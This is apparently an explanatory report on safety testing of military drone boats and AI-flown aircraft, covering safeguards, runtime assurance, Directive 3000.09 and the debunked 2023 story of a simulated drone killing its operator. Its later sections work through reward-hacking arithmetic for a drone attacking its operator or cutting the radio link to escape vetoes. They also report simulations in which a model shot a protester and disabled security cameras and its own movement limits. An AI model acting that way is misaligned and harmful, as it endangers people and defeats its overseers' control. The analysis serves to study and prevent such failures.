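The designers' rule was reasonable for a boat that was free to move, and they relied on the lock to keep the rule from applying to any other boat. Once the lock was gone, the software does not seem to have detected that the boat was under tow. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) lists the capsizing as an AI incident, but the lurch away from the towboat did not require any misjudgement by the software, because the 80-metre rule called for that movement.

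The towboat captain had no way to take control of the drone. A hand-held switch that cut the drone's engine might have saved his boat, provided the switch used a radio path independent of the autonomy software. The X-47B programme had given its landing signal officer a similar device for ordering a drone away from the carrier. Many harbour tugs have a hook that can release a towline under load. Releasing the line would have freed the towboat but left the drone loose in a harbour with nobody in control, so the engine switch would have been the better choice.

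### What a physical button adds to a software lock

After the accident, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, according to Manson. The companies, though rivals, also began sharing safety lessons.

A software lock is a value stored in a computer, so anyone whose messages the computer accepts can change it remotely, without seeing the boat. Removing a physical block requires someone to go to the boat, where they would probably see the towline. How much protection the block gives depends on what the button is connected to, which Manson does not specify.

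| Type of block | What can remove it | Could the mistaken message alone remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock stored in software | A message from an operator, or a software fault | Yes |
| Button that the same software reads | A person at the boat, or a software fault | No, unless the software mishandled it |
| Switch that breaks the engine's control circuit | A person at the boat, or an electrical fault | No |

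The switch in the last row gives the most independent protection, because the engine cannot respond to the software while the circuit is open. It is less convenient because someone has to approach the drone at sea to close the circuit. If autonomy mode came on at that moment, that person would be well within 80 metres of a boat programmed to move away. The remote command should therefore still be required after someone presses the button, and it should be sent only once that person is clear.

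The lock could also have checked the condition it was meant to enforce. In Manson's account, it was supposed to stay on until the boats were far enough out, but a message from the dock could remove it while they were still in the harbour. Software could have compared the boat's satellite position with a line on the chart and rejected the message. A sensor on the towing point could have blocked autonomy mode while the tow rope was under tension. Neither would be as independent as a switch in the engine circuit, but either would have caught this mistake without anyone having to visit the boat.

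The mode display addresses a different problem, which engineers call *mode confusion*: a person believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another, and so expects the wrong behaviour. The captain had good reason to think he was towing an inert hull. A display would be most useful before the tow began, when someone could check it and refuse to attach the rope if the drone was in the wrong mode. Once the boat is under way, its captain is mostly looking ahead, and a drone that changes mode may start moving before he can read the display.

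Under the Pentagon's ranking of safeguards, the button is an engineered safeguard and the display is only a warning. Towing the boats with the battery disconnected or the propeller mechanically disengaged would be a stronger safeguard, because no command could produce thrust. Crews would then have to reconnect the power at sea, which is slow and awkward with dozens of boats.

### Boats that stopped when they should have kept going

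A month earlier, in May 2025, the Navy had the opposite problem while trying to launch 30 drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software. Boats rejected their instructions and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal reported the failure that November, in an article by Shelby Holliday and colleagues excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. More than a dozen boats stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore.

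Idling appears to be a scripted failsafe. For one boat in empty water, it is a sensible response to an instruction the software cannot accept. It is less safe when a fault in shared software makes many boats idle at once among other traffic. An idling boat also drifts. At one knot, it would travel 10 nautical miles in 10 hours, and other crews might not see it in the dark.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Four sailors disagreed in a follow-up report, which the Journal saw. They complained of continuing safety violations and poor guidance from Anduril, and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The June accident did not confirm their diagnosis, because it involved L3Harris software and a boat that moved instead of stopping, but it showed that even an unarmed drone boat could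 put a life at risk during a test.

In July 2025, during another test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats, one boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the footage as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, and the other as a GARC. The GARC rode up on a wave just before the impact and seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

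Nobody was aboard either boat, but a technician could have been if the repair had required one. There would have been little time to warn him. At 22 knots, a GARC covers 80 metres in

80 ÷ (22 × 1,852 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 7 seconds.

It is unclear whose software was steering the GARC, or whether the GARC had the same 80-metre rule as the boat in June. If it did, the rule failed to keep it away from a stationary boat in open water, the kind of situation the rule was meant for. Stopping every moving boat as soon as one stalled would have been a simple protection, but the May exercise suggests this would work only with enough towboats nearby to collect the stopped boats.

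The source who spoke to Reuters blamed both the June and July accidents on a mix of software failures and human error. The physical button dealt with accidental commands but could not fix poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software. The July test went ahead only weeks after the stand-down.

### The paused contract and the companies' replies

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the pause, but neither the office nor the company would discuss it. The pause applied to one software supplier, not to drone boat testing as a whole. It is unclear whether the contract resumed.

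L3Harris told Reuters that it stood behind the safety of its product, and told Manson that the operator who made the mistake was not its employee. That addresses who sent the message, but not why the system accepted it from the dock while the boat was in harbour, or why removing one lock was enough to make the boat move. BlackSea, Saronic and the Navy declined to comment to Reuters on either accident. The Pentagon described its tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

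Anduril defended the May failure more openly. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote in a statement that Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It said that large exercises are the right place to find faults because they bring together systems built on different assumptions, and that it had fixed this fault before testing resumed. Anduril runs thousands of tests a year, and it compared its setbacks to a Starship rocket blowing up on launch. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that people resented the company for disrupting their industry.

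Some failures are normal in testing, as with the V-BAT. But rocket ranges clear people away before a launch, while sailors had to go out at night to collect the drone boats. In its argument, Anduril also does not address the sailors' complaint about the guidance they had received, and the sailors were not business rivals with a reason to resent the company.

### Drone boats in 2026

In December 2025 the Navy created a single office for robotic and autonomous systems, led by Rebecca Gassler, to take over work spread across about 20 programme offices. Gassler told senators in April 2026 that the technology had matured and that the Navy was moving from paying for prototypes to buying finished boats, some of which arrived within a week of the contract, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). Her written testimony added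 that uncrewed vessels would go through the same cycle of maintenance, training and certification as the rest of the fleet. Certification could be a good time to check that the locks work, but quick purchases leave the Navy less time to find faults before crews start handling the boats.

Responsibility for the boats may still be unclear. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) reported in June that the Navy had taken some steps to organise better, but listed all three of GAO's recommendations as open, including one to define the roles of everyone involved. The report covers the Navy's management of drones in general, not the capsizing. But the boat at Channel Islands Harbor had a hull from one company, software from another and an operator whom the software company said it did not employ. With so many organisations involved, someone has to decide who may remove a lock and who can stop the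 boat.

In March 2026, Jeans reported in *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* that the United States was using drone speedboats for patrols in its operations against Iran. A source told Jeans that another GARC had become inoperable during a failed test in the Middle East in the preceding weeks. That July, American forces used three Corsairs, the model that had stalled a year earlier, to strike a naval base at Bandar Abbas. A GARC also took part in its first live-fire exercise, the sinking of the old assault ship *Peleliu* off Hawaii. According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable in 2025 with putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

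A successful strike is weak evidence that a boat is safe for the people who launch it, because the boat is usually far from them when it strikes. In June 2025, the danger arose in harbour, while the drone was being towed. The Navy is now buying much larger vessels. In September 2026, it ordered 30 medium-sized ones from three companies at about $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). If one of those started its engines under tow, it could do far more damage than a 16-foot speedboat.

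## Aircraft flown by AI: the X-62A and the drone wingmen

The drone boat that capsized its towboat was following an 80-metre rule, which an engineer could have read beforehand to work out what it would do to a boat on a rope. Some of the software that now flies military aircraft contains no such rules. Its developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program makes a huge number of simulated flights, scores points for good results and gradually adjusts a neural network to score more. The finished network turns measurements into control movements, but nobody can list in advance what it will do in every situation. Test teams therefore add limits that are meant to work whatever the network does.

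### Layers around a learned pilot

In July 2023 a US Air Force squadron flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, with software trained in this way. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a 2024 MIT workshop talk by squadron member Ryan Bowers and MIT safety researcher John Thomas, describes how the team kept the flights safe. The learned software, called an agent in the talk, could give only three commands: how hard to pull, how fast to roll and how much throttle to use. The team put several safeguards around it.

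- **Training within limits.** The developers trained the agent in simulation to stay within permitted speeds and heights. This makes a violation less likely but can't rule one out, because a real aircraft never behaves exactly like a simulated one.
- **Command limiters.** The aircraft's own flight computer clips each command to a minimum and a maximum. If the agent demands a 7-g pull and the limit is 4 g, the aircraft pulls 4 g.
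- **Envelope trips.** If the aircraft leaves its permitted range of speed or height, the flight computer switches the agent off. The agent also has a trip of its own and should switch itself off.
- **Manual disable.** A remote pilot can switch the agent off at any time.
- **Briefed abort limits.** Before the flight, the team agrees on limits at which the pilot must switch the agent off, and discusses the unsafe behaviour that might occur.

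When the agent is switched off, the flight computer flies a short transition manoeuvre that levels the wings and nose and steadies the speed, then gives the remote pilot control. Without this manoeuvre, the pilot might take over a jet that is on its side and pointing at the ground.

An envelope trip must leave enough height for that recovery. As with the F-16's automatic pull-up, a faster descent needs far more height, so the team has to set the trip for the steepest dive the agent could enter.

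The two envelope trips are also less independent than they look. In the control diagram that Bowers and Thomas show, the agent gets the aircraft's condition and its limits from the flight computer. If that computer has the wrong height, both trips could fail together, a common-cause failure, and the remote pilot might see the same wrong figure. The best remaining protection would be the chase pilot, who follows in another aircraft and can report a problem by voice.

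### Looking for dangerous commands with STPA

The team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find gaps like this. Analysts using STPA start with the accidents they want to prevent, whereas many older methods of hazard analysis start with a part that breaks and trace the consequences. The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls the aircraft, with commands going down and information coming back. They then ask how each command could be dangerous and what could lead a person or a computer to give it.

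A command can be unsafe in four ways. Bowers and Thomas use the example of a drone like the X-47B and its command to abandon a landing. The example in the second row is theirs, and the others are this report's own, added to show the method.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The drone keeps approaching a blocked deck |
| The controller gives it in the wrong conditions | The drone abandons a landing with too little fuel to try again |
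| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The drone starts to climb too late to clear the ship |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The drone stops climbing before it is clear |

The analysts then work out how the second case could happen:

1. The drone is low on fuel. High up, it measures a strong sideslip, meaning that it is moving partly sideways through the air. The software takes this as a sign of a strong crosswind at the landing site. It has no measurement from the ground, because the designers considered one redundant.
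2. A rule tells the software to abandon the landing at once if the crosswind is too strong. No rule gives low fuel priority.
3. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine. The display does not show the drone's own crosswind estimate, so the operator expects it to land.
4. The drone climbs away without warning. The operator asks it to land again, and it abandons that landing for the same reason. By the time the operator realises that only a command to force the landing will work, the fuel may have run out.

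Nothing has broken in this example. The software followed its rules, and the operator made a sensible decision with the information on the screen. A wind reading from the ground would help, and so would a rule that put low fuel ahead of crosswind, but a more reliable computer would not.

A neural network has no readable rules for analysts to go through like this. For the XQ-58A, the analysts treated the agent as a closed box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the safeguards around it would be sufficient. They found three weaknesses.

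The limiters checked the size of each command but not the combination. Suppose the agent rolls the jet to 120 degrees, so that it is partly upside down, and then pulls 4 g. The limiters might allow both commands. But the pull now points partly at the ground, and the jet's downward acceleration is

1 − 4 × cos 120° = 3 g,

three times that of a falling stone. The limiters also kept no record of earlier commands, so they could not stop the agent from rocking the aircraft from side to side in ever larger swings.

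The second weakness was that the team could not easily change the limits at which the flight computer switched the agent off. To test the switch-off, they would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits. With adjustable limits, they could have set an artificial floor thousands of metres up and tested the switch-off there, with plenty of room to recover if it failed.

The remote pilot's display was also misleading. "Autonomy mode" could be on when the agent was not in control, and nothing directly showed the pilot what the agent was doing. This could cause the same mode confusion as on the towboat, whose captain thought he was pulling an inert hull.

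Bowers and Thomas judge the arrangement "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's design was already fixed, so the team had to cover some of the gaps with test procedures, which rank near the bottom of the order of preference for safeguards. They recommend doing the analysis during design. Thomas helped develop STPA and has a reason to speak well of it, but the weaknesses it exposed are specific and easy to understand. STPA's main limitation is that it produces no probabilities, so an assessor who has to rate a hazard as Remote or Improbable must get that figure from somewhere else.

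### What runtime assurance guarantees

A mechanism that could catch the bad combination of roll and pull is *runtime assurance*. It has four parts:

- A complex controller, such as a neural network, flies the aircraft most of the time.
- A simpler backup controller can do little except get the aircraft to safety. Engineers can verify it because it does so little.
- A monitor keeps checking whether the backup could still save the aircraft.
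- A switching rule determines when the backup takes over.

An envelope trip compares one reading with a fixed limit. The monitor makes a prediction. Call a state of the aircraft (its position, speed and attitude) *recoverable* if the backup could take over there and keep the aircraft safe from then on. If S is the set of safe states, and B(t, x) is the state that the backup reaches t seconds after taking over in state x, then the set of recoverable states is

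R = {x : B(t, x) is in S for all t ≥ 0}.

The switching rule lets the complex controller fly until the next check only if every state it could reach by then is in R. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose, for example, that a jet's backup needs one second to roll it upright and then accelerates it upwards at 10 metres per second squared. The jet is 640 metres up and descending at 100 metres a second. By the same calculation as for the F-16, a recovery would use 100 × 1 + 100² ÷ (2 × 10) = 600 metres, so the jet can still recover. The worst the network could do before the next check, a tenth of a second later, is pull the jet downwards at 3 g. That would leave it at about 630 metres, descending at 103 metres a second, and a recovery from there needs about 633 metres. The backup therefore has to take over now, with 40 metres to spare.

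The aircraft starts in a recoverable state. At each check, if the aircraft would no longer be in a recoverable state by the next check, the backup takes over while it still is. The aircraft therefore never leaves the safe set, however bad the network's commands are. This guarantee is strong because proving it doesn't require understanding the network.

But the proof depends on several assumptions. The set S includes only the dangers that somebody thought of and that the sensors can detect. A monitor that has a map of the ground but cannot detect other aircraft will not prevent a collision with another jet. The prediction must also match the real aircraft. If the jet is heavier than calculated or has ice on its wings, it may not be able to pull up as hard as predicted. The monitor and backup must also keep working when the network fails, which is doubtful if they share its computer or power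 supply.

Two monitors can also conflict. One may command a climb to avoid a hill while the other commands a descent to avoid an aircraft, so engineers have to decide beforehand which has priority. If another aircraft appears too late, there may be no way to recover.

The guarantee does not cover how well the network flies. A network that flies badly may keep running into its limits, so that the backup interrupts it every few seconds. To reduce these interruptions, engineers can use a filter that changes each unsafe command as little as possible instead of taking over completely, but its calculation is usually more complicated and so harder to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the 2021 survey that also covers the F-16's automatic pull-up, describes both designs.

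### Dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 with computers that can make it handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards in California had used it for decades to train test pilots. It was convenient for testing machine-learned software because it already had a safety pilot, who could take over with the ordinary F-16 controls, and automatic trips that could switch off an experimental controller.

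DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the experiment. In a simulated contest DARPA held in August 2020, a machine-learning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. The agent relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force rules forbid in training because the aircraft might collide. A simulated collision does no damage, so an agent will risk one unless its developers penalise it. Developers had to build the safety rules into such software's training before anyone could fly with it.

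Learned software first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA announced in April 2024 that, by September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Changing the software so quickly let the team correct differences between the simulator and the real aircraft, but it also made earlier flights weaker evidence of safety, because they had tested slightly different software.

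In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, went on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose encounters, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If 1,200 is their combined speed and they were heading straight at each other, they were

2,000 ÷ 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds

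apart, since 1,200 miles an hour is 1,760 feet a second. They would have aimed to pass to one side, but if the agent had turned the wrong way at that point, a safety pilot would barely have had time to react. His switch was a good safeguard against slower problems, such as a drift towards the ground or odd behaviour between fights. In the closest passes, the crews depended mainly on the agent's training, the automatic limits and the pilot of the other jet.

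According to DARPA, the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The agency did not say who won. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the Air Force, rode in the front seat while machine-learning software flew the aircraft in another mock fight. The Air Force reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

These are impressive results, but they are weak evidence about how often a person would be needed. DARPA's statement covers the dogfights and not the development flights before them. Suppose, generously, that nobody had to take over on any of the 21 flights and that the software never changed. By the method used for missile termination systems, 21 successes in a row show a reliability of only

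0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.87

at 95 percent confidence. A pilot might still have to take over on about one flight in eight. The record supports flying the agent with a safety pilot aboard. It does not show that the pilot could stay on the ground.

### The YFQ-42A crash

The Air Force is nevertheless buying jets with no seat for a safety pilot. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed "wingmen" that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In April 2024 it chose General Atomics and Anduril to build the first ones, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A respectively. Learned software is one way to direct such aircraft, but whatever software plans the mission, an autopilot beneath it keeps the jet flying.

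On 6 April 2026, at about 1 p.m., a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert shortly after taking off from an airport owned by General Atomics. Nobody was injured. The company paused flight tests "in an abundance of caution", according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*. IMPO's *General Atomics Drone Prototype Crashes in California* quotes a spokesman, C. Mark Brinkley, as saying that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". Whatever kept people away from the crash site did work, but no safeguard saved the aircraft, which was a total loss.

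General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the mishap to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new, high-performance design developed for this aircraft. The error seems to have been in more ordinary flight-control software, and nothing in either account suggests that a learned agent made a bad decision.

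Such an error is especially dangerous during take-off. The lowest speed at which an aircraft can fly rises with the square root of its weight. With made-up figures, suppose the autopilot's figure is 4,000 kilograms, the jet really weighs 5,000, and the autopilot has calculated a minimum speed of 130 knots. The true minimum is

130 × √(5,000 ÷ 4,000) ≈ 145 knots.

At 140 knots the autopilot calculates a comfortable margin, but the jet is about to stall. An error in the centre of gravity means that a given movement of the tail surfaces raises the nose more or less than the autopilot's calculations predict, so the autopilot may raise it too far or not enough. General Atomics did not disclose the size or direction of the errors.

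Runtime assurance might not have helped. If the monitor had used the same wrong weight, it would have predicted a recovery that the aircraft could not fly. Even with the right weight, a jet that has just left the runway has almost no height in which to recover. A check before takeoff looks more promising. An interlock could compare the autopilot's figures with a separate measurement, perhaps from sensors in the landing gear, and keep the brakes on if they disagree, which would delay the flight by a few hours but avoid losing the aircraft.

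The company and the Air Force investigated together, and technical authorities approved a change to the software, so the manufacturer did not clear its own repair. General Atomics continued ground tests in the meantime. Brinkley told Defense One (2026) that flights resumed on Wednesday 20 May, the day before the company announced it. The pause lasted just over six weeks, which was long enough to find and correct one mistake, but it is less clear whether it was long enough to look for others in the same new autopilot.

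### Missile launches that a person authorised

Two months later the Air Force reported the first missile launch from one of these aircraft. Over an isolated part of the Mojave Desert, a YFQ-44A fired a real AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target instead of a real aircraft.

The testers had approached the launch in stages, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*:

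1. The aircraft carried inert missiles, which cannot fire, while engineers measured how the extra load affected its handling.
2. The team tested the data link between the aircraft and the weapon. In a simulated environment, they checked that the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely.
3. The aircraft fired a live missile.

The team added a new danger at each stage only after checking something that stage depended on. TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reports that the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under its wings. Their weight and drag therefore affect how it flies. An aircraft can crash if its autopilot has the wrong figures for these effects, as one did in April.

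A human operator had to authorise the launch, after which the aircraft completed the firing sequence itself, according to Air Data News' *US Air Force fires missile from YFQ-44A drone for first time*. Air Force Materiel Command also stressed that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. The authorisation requirement works as an interlock, because the missile should stay on the aircraft unless a person sends a valid command. The test is good evidence that the aircraft fires after it receives permission, but to show that it never fires without permission, testers would have to try lost links, garbled messages and commands in the wrong order. The data-link trials may have included these cases, but the Air Force described only commands that the aircraft carried out correctly.

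The YFQ-42A has since become the first of the wingmen to fire an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, again at a digital target over the Mojave, according to Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The report appeared on 1 December 2026, about six months after the aircraft returned to flight.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon as autonomous if the weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The drone wingmen count as semi-autonomous as long as a person chooses each target.

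The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase did not appear in the version before 2023. The current version requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much judgment is appropriate.

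Its testing rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, requires:

- rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests, including an analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system
- tests to confirm that AI meets its design requirements and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data
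- new tests when software changes after the first operational trials, to confirm that the change has not weakened critical safety features
- extra testing, when the Pentagon's test office asks for it, of any new state in which the weapon can operate.

The third rule addresses the problem of the 100,000 changed lines, but it applies only after the first operational trials. A prototype like the X-62A may change from week to week long before then.

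The Department of Defense requires weapons to have controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The XQ-58A's display could show autonomy mode when the agent was not in control, which would have fit this rule poorly. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. The department's AI principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

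But the directive does not specify how quickly a stop must work, or require the means of stopping to be independent of the software it stops. It also does not require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who can intervene during an attack. That ability is part of the definition of an *operator-supervised* weapon, one type of autonomous weapon.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

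The directive protects test crews less than it protects the people a weapon might hit by mistake. Its stated purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against the wrong people or objects. The second approval is required before fielding, which AGORA's copy defines to exclude tests, exercises and experiments, so it comes too late to protect anyone in a trial. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles, so it probably did not cover the X-62A's dogfights, which involved no live weapons, and it may not have covered the drone boat at Channel Islands Harbor. Crews in those tests depend on the general safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and on the rules of the range.

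A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That made the deadline 3 September. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list kept by the Department of War (the newer name for the Department of Defense), still showed the version of 25 January 2023 with no changes. No replacement appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 rules seem to remain in force.

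People disagree about what the update should do. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because the lethal decision may be made in that software rather than in the drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing policy. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

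In a letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of how the changes might increase the danger to American troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on them. He requested an answer by 26 June. His concern is reasonable because the memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a test that delays a weapon can easily look unnecessary until it finds a fault.

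## The 2023 story of an AI drone that attacked its operator

Senator Gallego feared that an AI weapon might attack its own side. The best-known story of such an attack comes from a May 2023 conference in London, but nobody ran the simulation it describes.

The speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had worked on the F-16's automatic pull-up system, and he headed a test group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the Air Force was trying out AI on drones. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on 23 and 24 May, he warned that AI is easy to deceive and can reach its goals in unexpected ways. His example appears in the Society's account of the event, by Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*:

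1. In a simulation, trainers gave a drone points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each attack.
2. The operator sometimes refused to let the drone attack a site it had correctly identified, which cost it points. The drone killed the operator.
3. The trainers began deducting points for killing the operator. The drone then destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to stop attacks.

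This would have been deliberate disobedience, since the drone acted against an order because the order kept it from scoring.

### How the story spread and who corrected it

Robinson and Bridgewater put the example near the end of a long article, under a heading that mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Excerpts then circulated on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The Irish Times (2023) reported the story as a test and included the Air Force's denial further down. A video posted on Instagram on 2 June also presented it as fact, and Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*.

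The Air Force denied the story on the evening of 1 June, and the Society added a correction the next day. Hamilton told the Society that he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Full Fact could not establish who had devised the thought experiment (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

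An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, said the colonel's comments had been "taken out of context". This is hard to accept, because the Society quoted him as saying "We were training it in simulation". His own explanation, that he misspoke, fits the quotation better. The colonel supplied the whole story himself, whereas in the SWORDS rumour of 2008 journalists had embellished an official's remark.

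The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure test at Eglin. But Hamilton was in charge of AI testing and would have known. According to the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, experts in defence and AI were very sceptical before he corrected himself. Full Fact found no evidence that the simulation had taken place.

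Some outlets never corrected their versions, which still presented the story as fact online in 2026. The Belarusian broadcaster CTV.by credits the story to The Guardian via a Russian news agency. TV Azteca's *Dron operado por Inteligencia Artificial mata a su operador humano* (2023) adds that the AI's strategies included attacks on people and infrastructure in the United States, which Hamilton did not say. The Belarusian article is undated and may be as old as the Mexican one, so both are probably old mistakes rather than new reporting.

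### Would an attack on the operator earn more points?

Hamilton maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Some simple arithmetic can test this, because reinforcement learning pushes software towards whatever scores best. Suppose a drone faces five missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes 40 percent of attacks, or two in five on average. A drone that obeys earns an average of

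(5 − 2) × 10 = 30 points.

A drone that removes the operator before the first veto can destroy all five sites and earn 50. Interfering is therefore worth 20 points.

A penalty of more than 20 points for harming the operator would make an attack on the operator worth less than obeying. With a penalty of 25, for example, the attack leaves 50 − 25 = 25 points. But the drone could still earn 50 by cutting the radio link, which harms nobody. The trainers could add a penalty for destroying the tower, but they would also have to think in advance of every other way the drone might lose the signal, such as flying behind a hill.

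A better remedy is to keep vetoes from lowering the drone's score. If the drone also gets 10 points for each vetoed site it leaves alone, it earns 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50 by obeying, the same as by interfering. A small extra penalty for losing contact would then make obeying the best choice. If the drone got more than 10 points for a vetoed site, it could score best by seeking out targets the operator was likely to refuse. Theories of machines that accept being stopped start from the same difficulty.

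| Rule | Drone obeys | Drone attacks the operator | Drone cuts the radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each site destroyed | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| The same, with a 25-point penalty for harming the operator | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 points for each site destroyed and each vetoed site left alone | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 points for each site destroyed, but the drone cannot fire without a yes | 30 | 0 | 0 |

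In the first three rows, the drone may fire unless the operator objects. Hamilton's story doesn't make clear whether his drone worked this way. If it needed approval for every shot, it could not have fired on the operator, and removing the operator some other way would have left no one to approve the shots that earned it points. The War Zone asked how the drone could have attacked if it needed human approval, and why the trainers had deducted points for attacks on friendly forces instead of blocking them. Such a block is an interlock, and it works regardless of the score as long as the learned software cannot change it.

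The sums also assume that interference always succeeds. If a failed attempt ended the flight with no points, interfering would raise the expected score only when its chance of success was above 30 ÷ 50, or 60 percent.

The behaviour follows from Hamilton's premises if the drone may fire without the operator's approval and has a good chance of silencing them. It is an extreme case of *reward hacking*, in which software exploits a loophole in its scoring instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a milder example, a drone that earns points for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low.

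### What the drone would have to know, do and learn

A high score for interfering can produce this behaviour only if the software can also represent the operator, act on the link between them, and train in situations where interfering raises its score.

To represent the operator, the software needs information about the person or the tower and must connect it to the vetoes. No publicly known American military system seems to have met these conditions in 2023. Nothing in the published description of the XQ-58A's learned software, for example, suggests that it had any information about the remote pilot.

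General-purpose AI models can now recognise a person who is in the way. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put five of them in control of a simulated delivery robot. In one scene, a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, and GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs before continuing the delivery. Three of the models never shot anyone in any scene, so capable models do not inevitably behave this way.

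*Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes another result that is closer to the story of the tower. In three runs of a scene with a graffiti vandal, GPT-5.6 entered a staff-only room, switched off the security cameras and removed restrictions on its own movement. But neither the protester nor the vandal was the robot's operator, and the tests used civilian models in a simulation, not weapons software.

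AI-flown aircraft in 2023 also mostly lacked the ability to affect the link. The XQ-58A's software could only fly the aircraft, so it could lose the link only by steering out of radio contact. The drone wingmen of 2026 have fired real missiles, but these were air-to-air weapons, and a person had to authorise the first launch.

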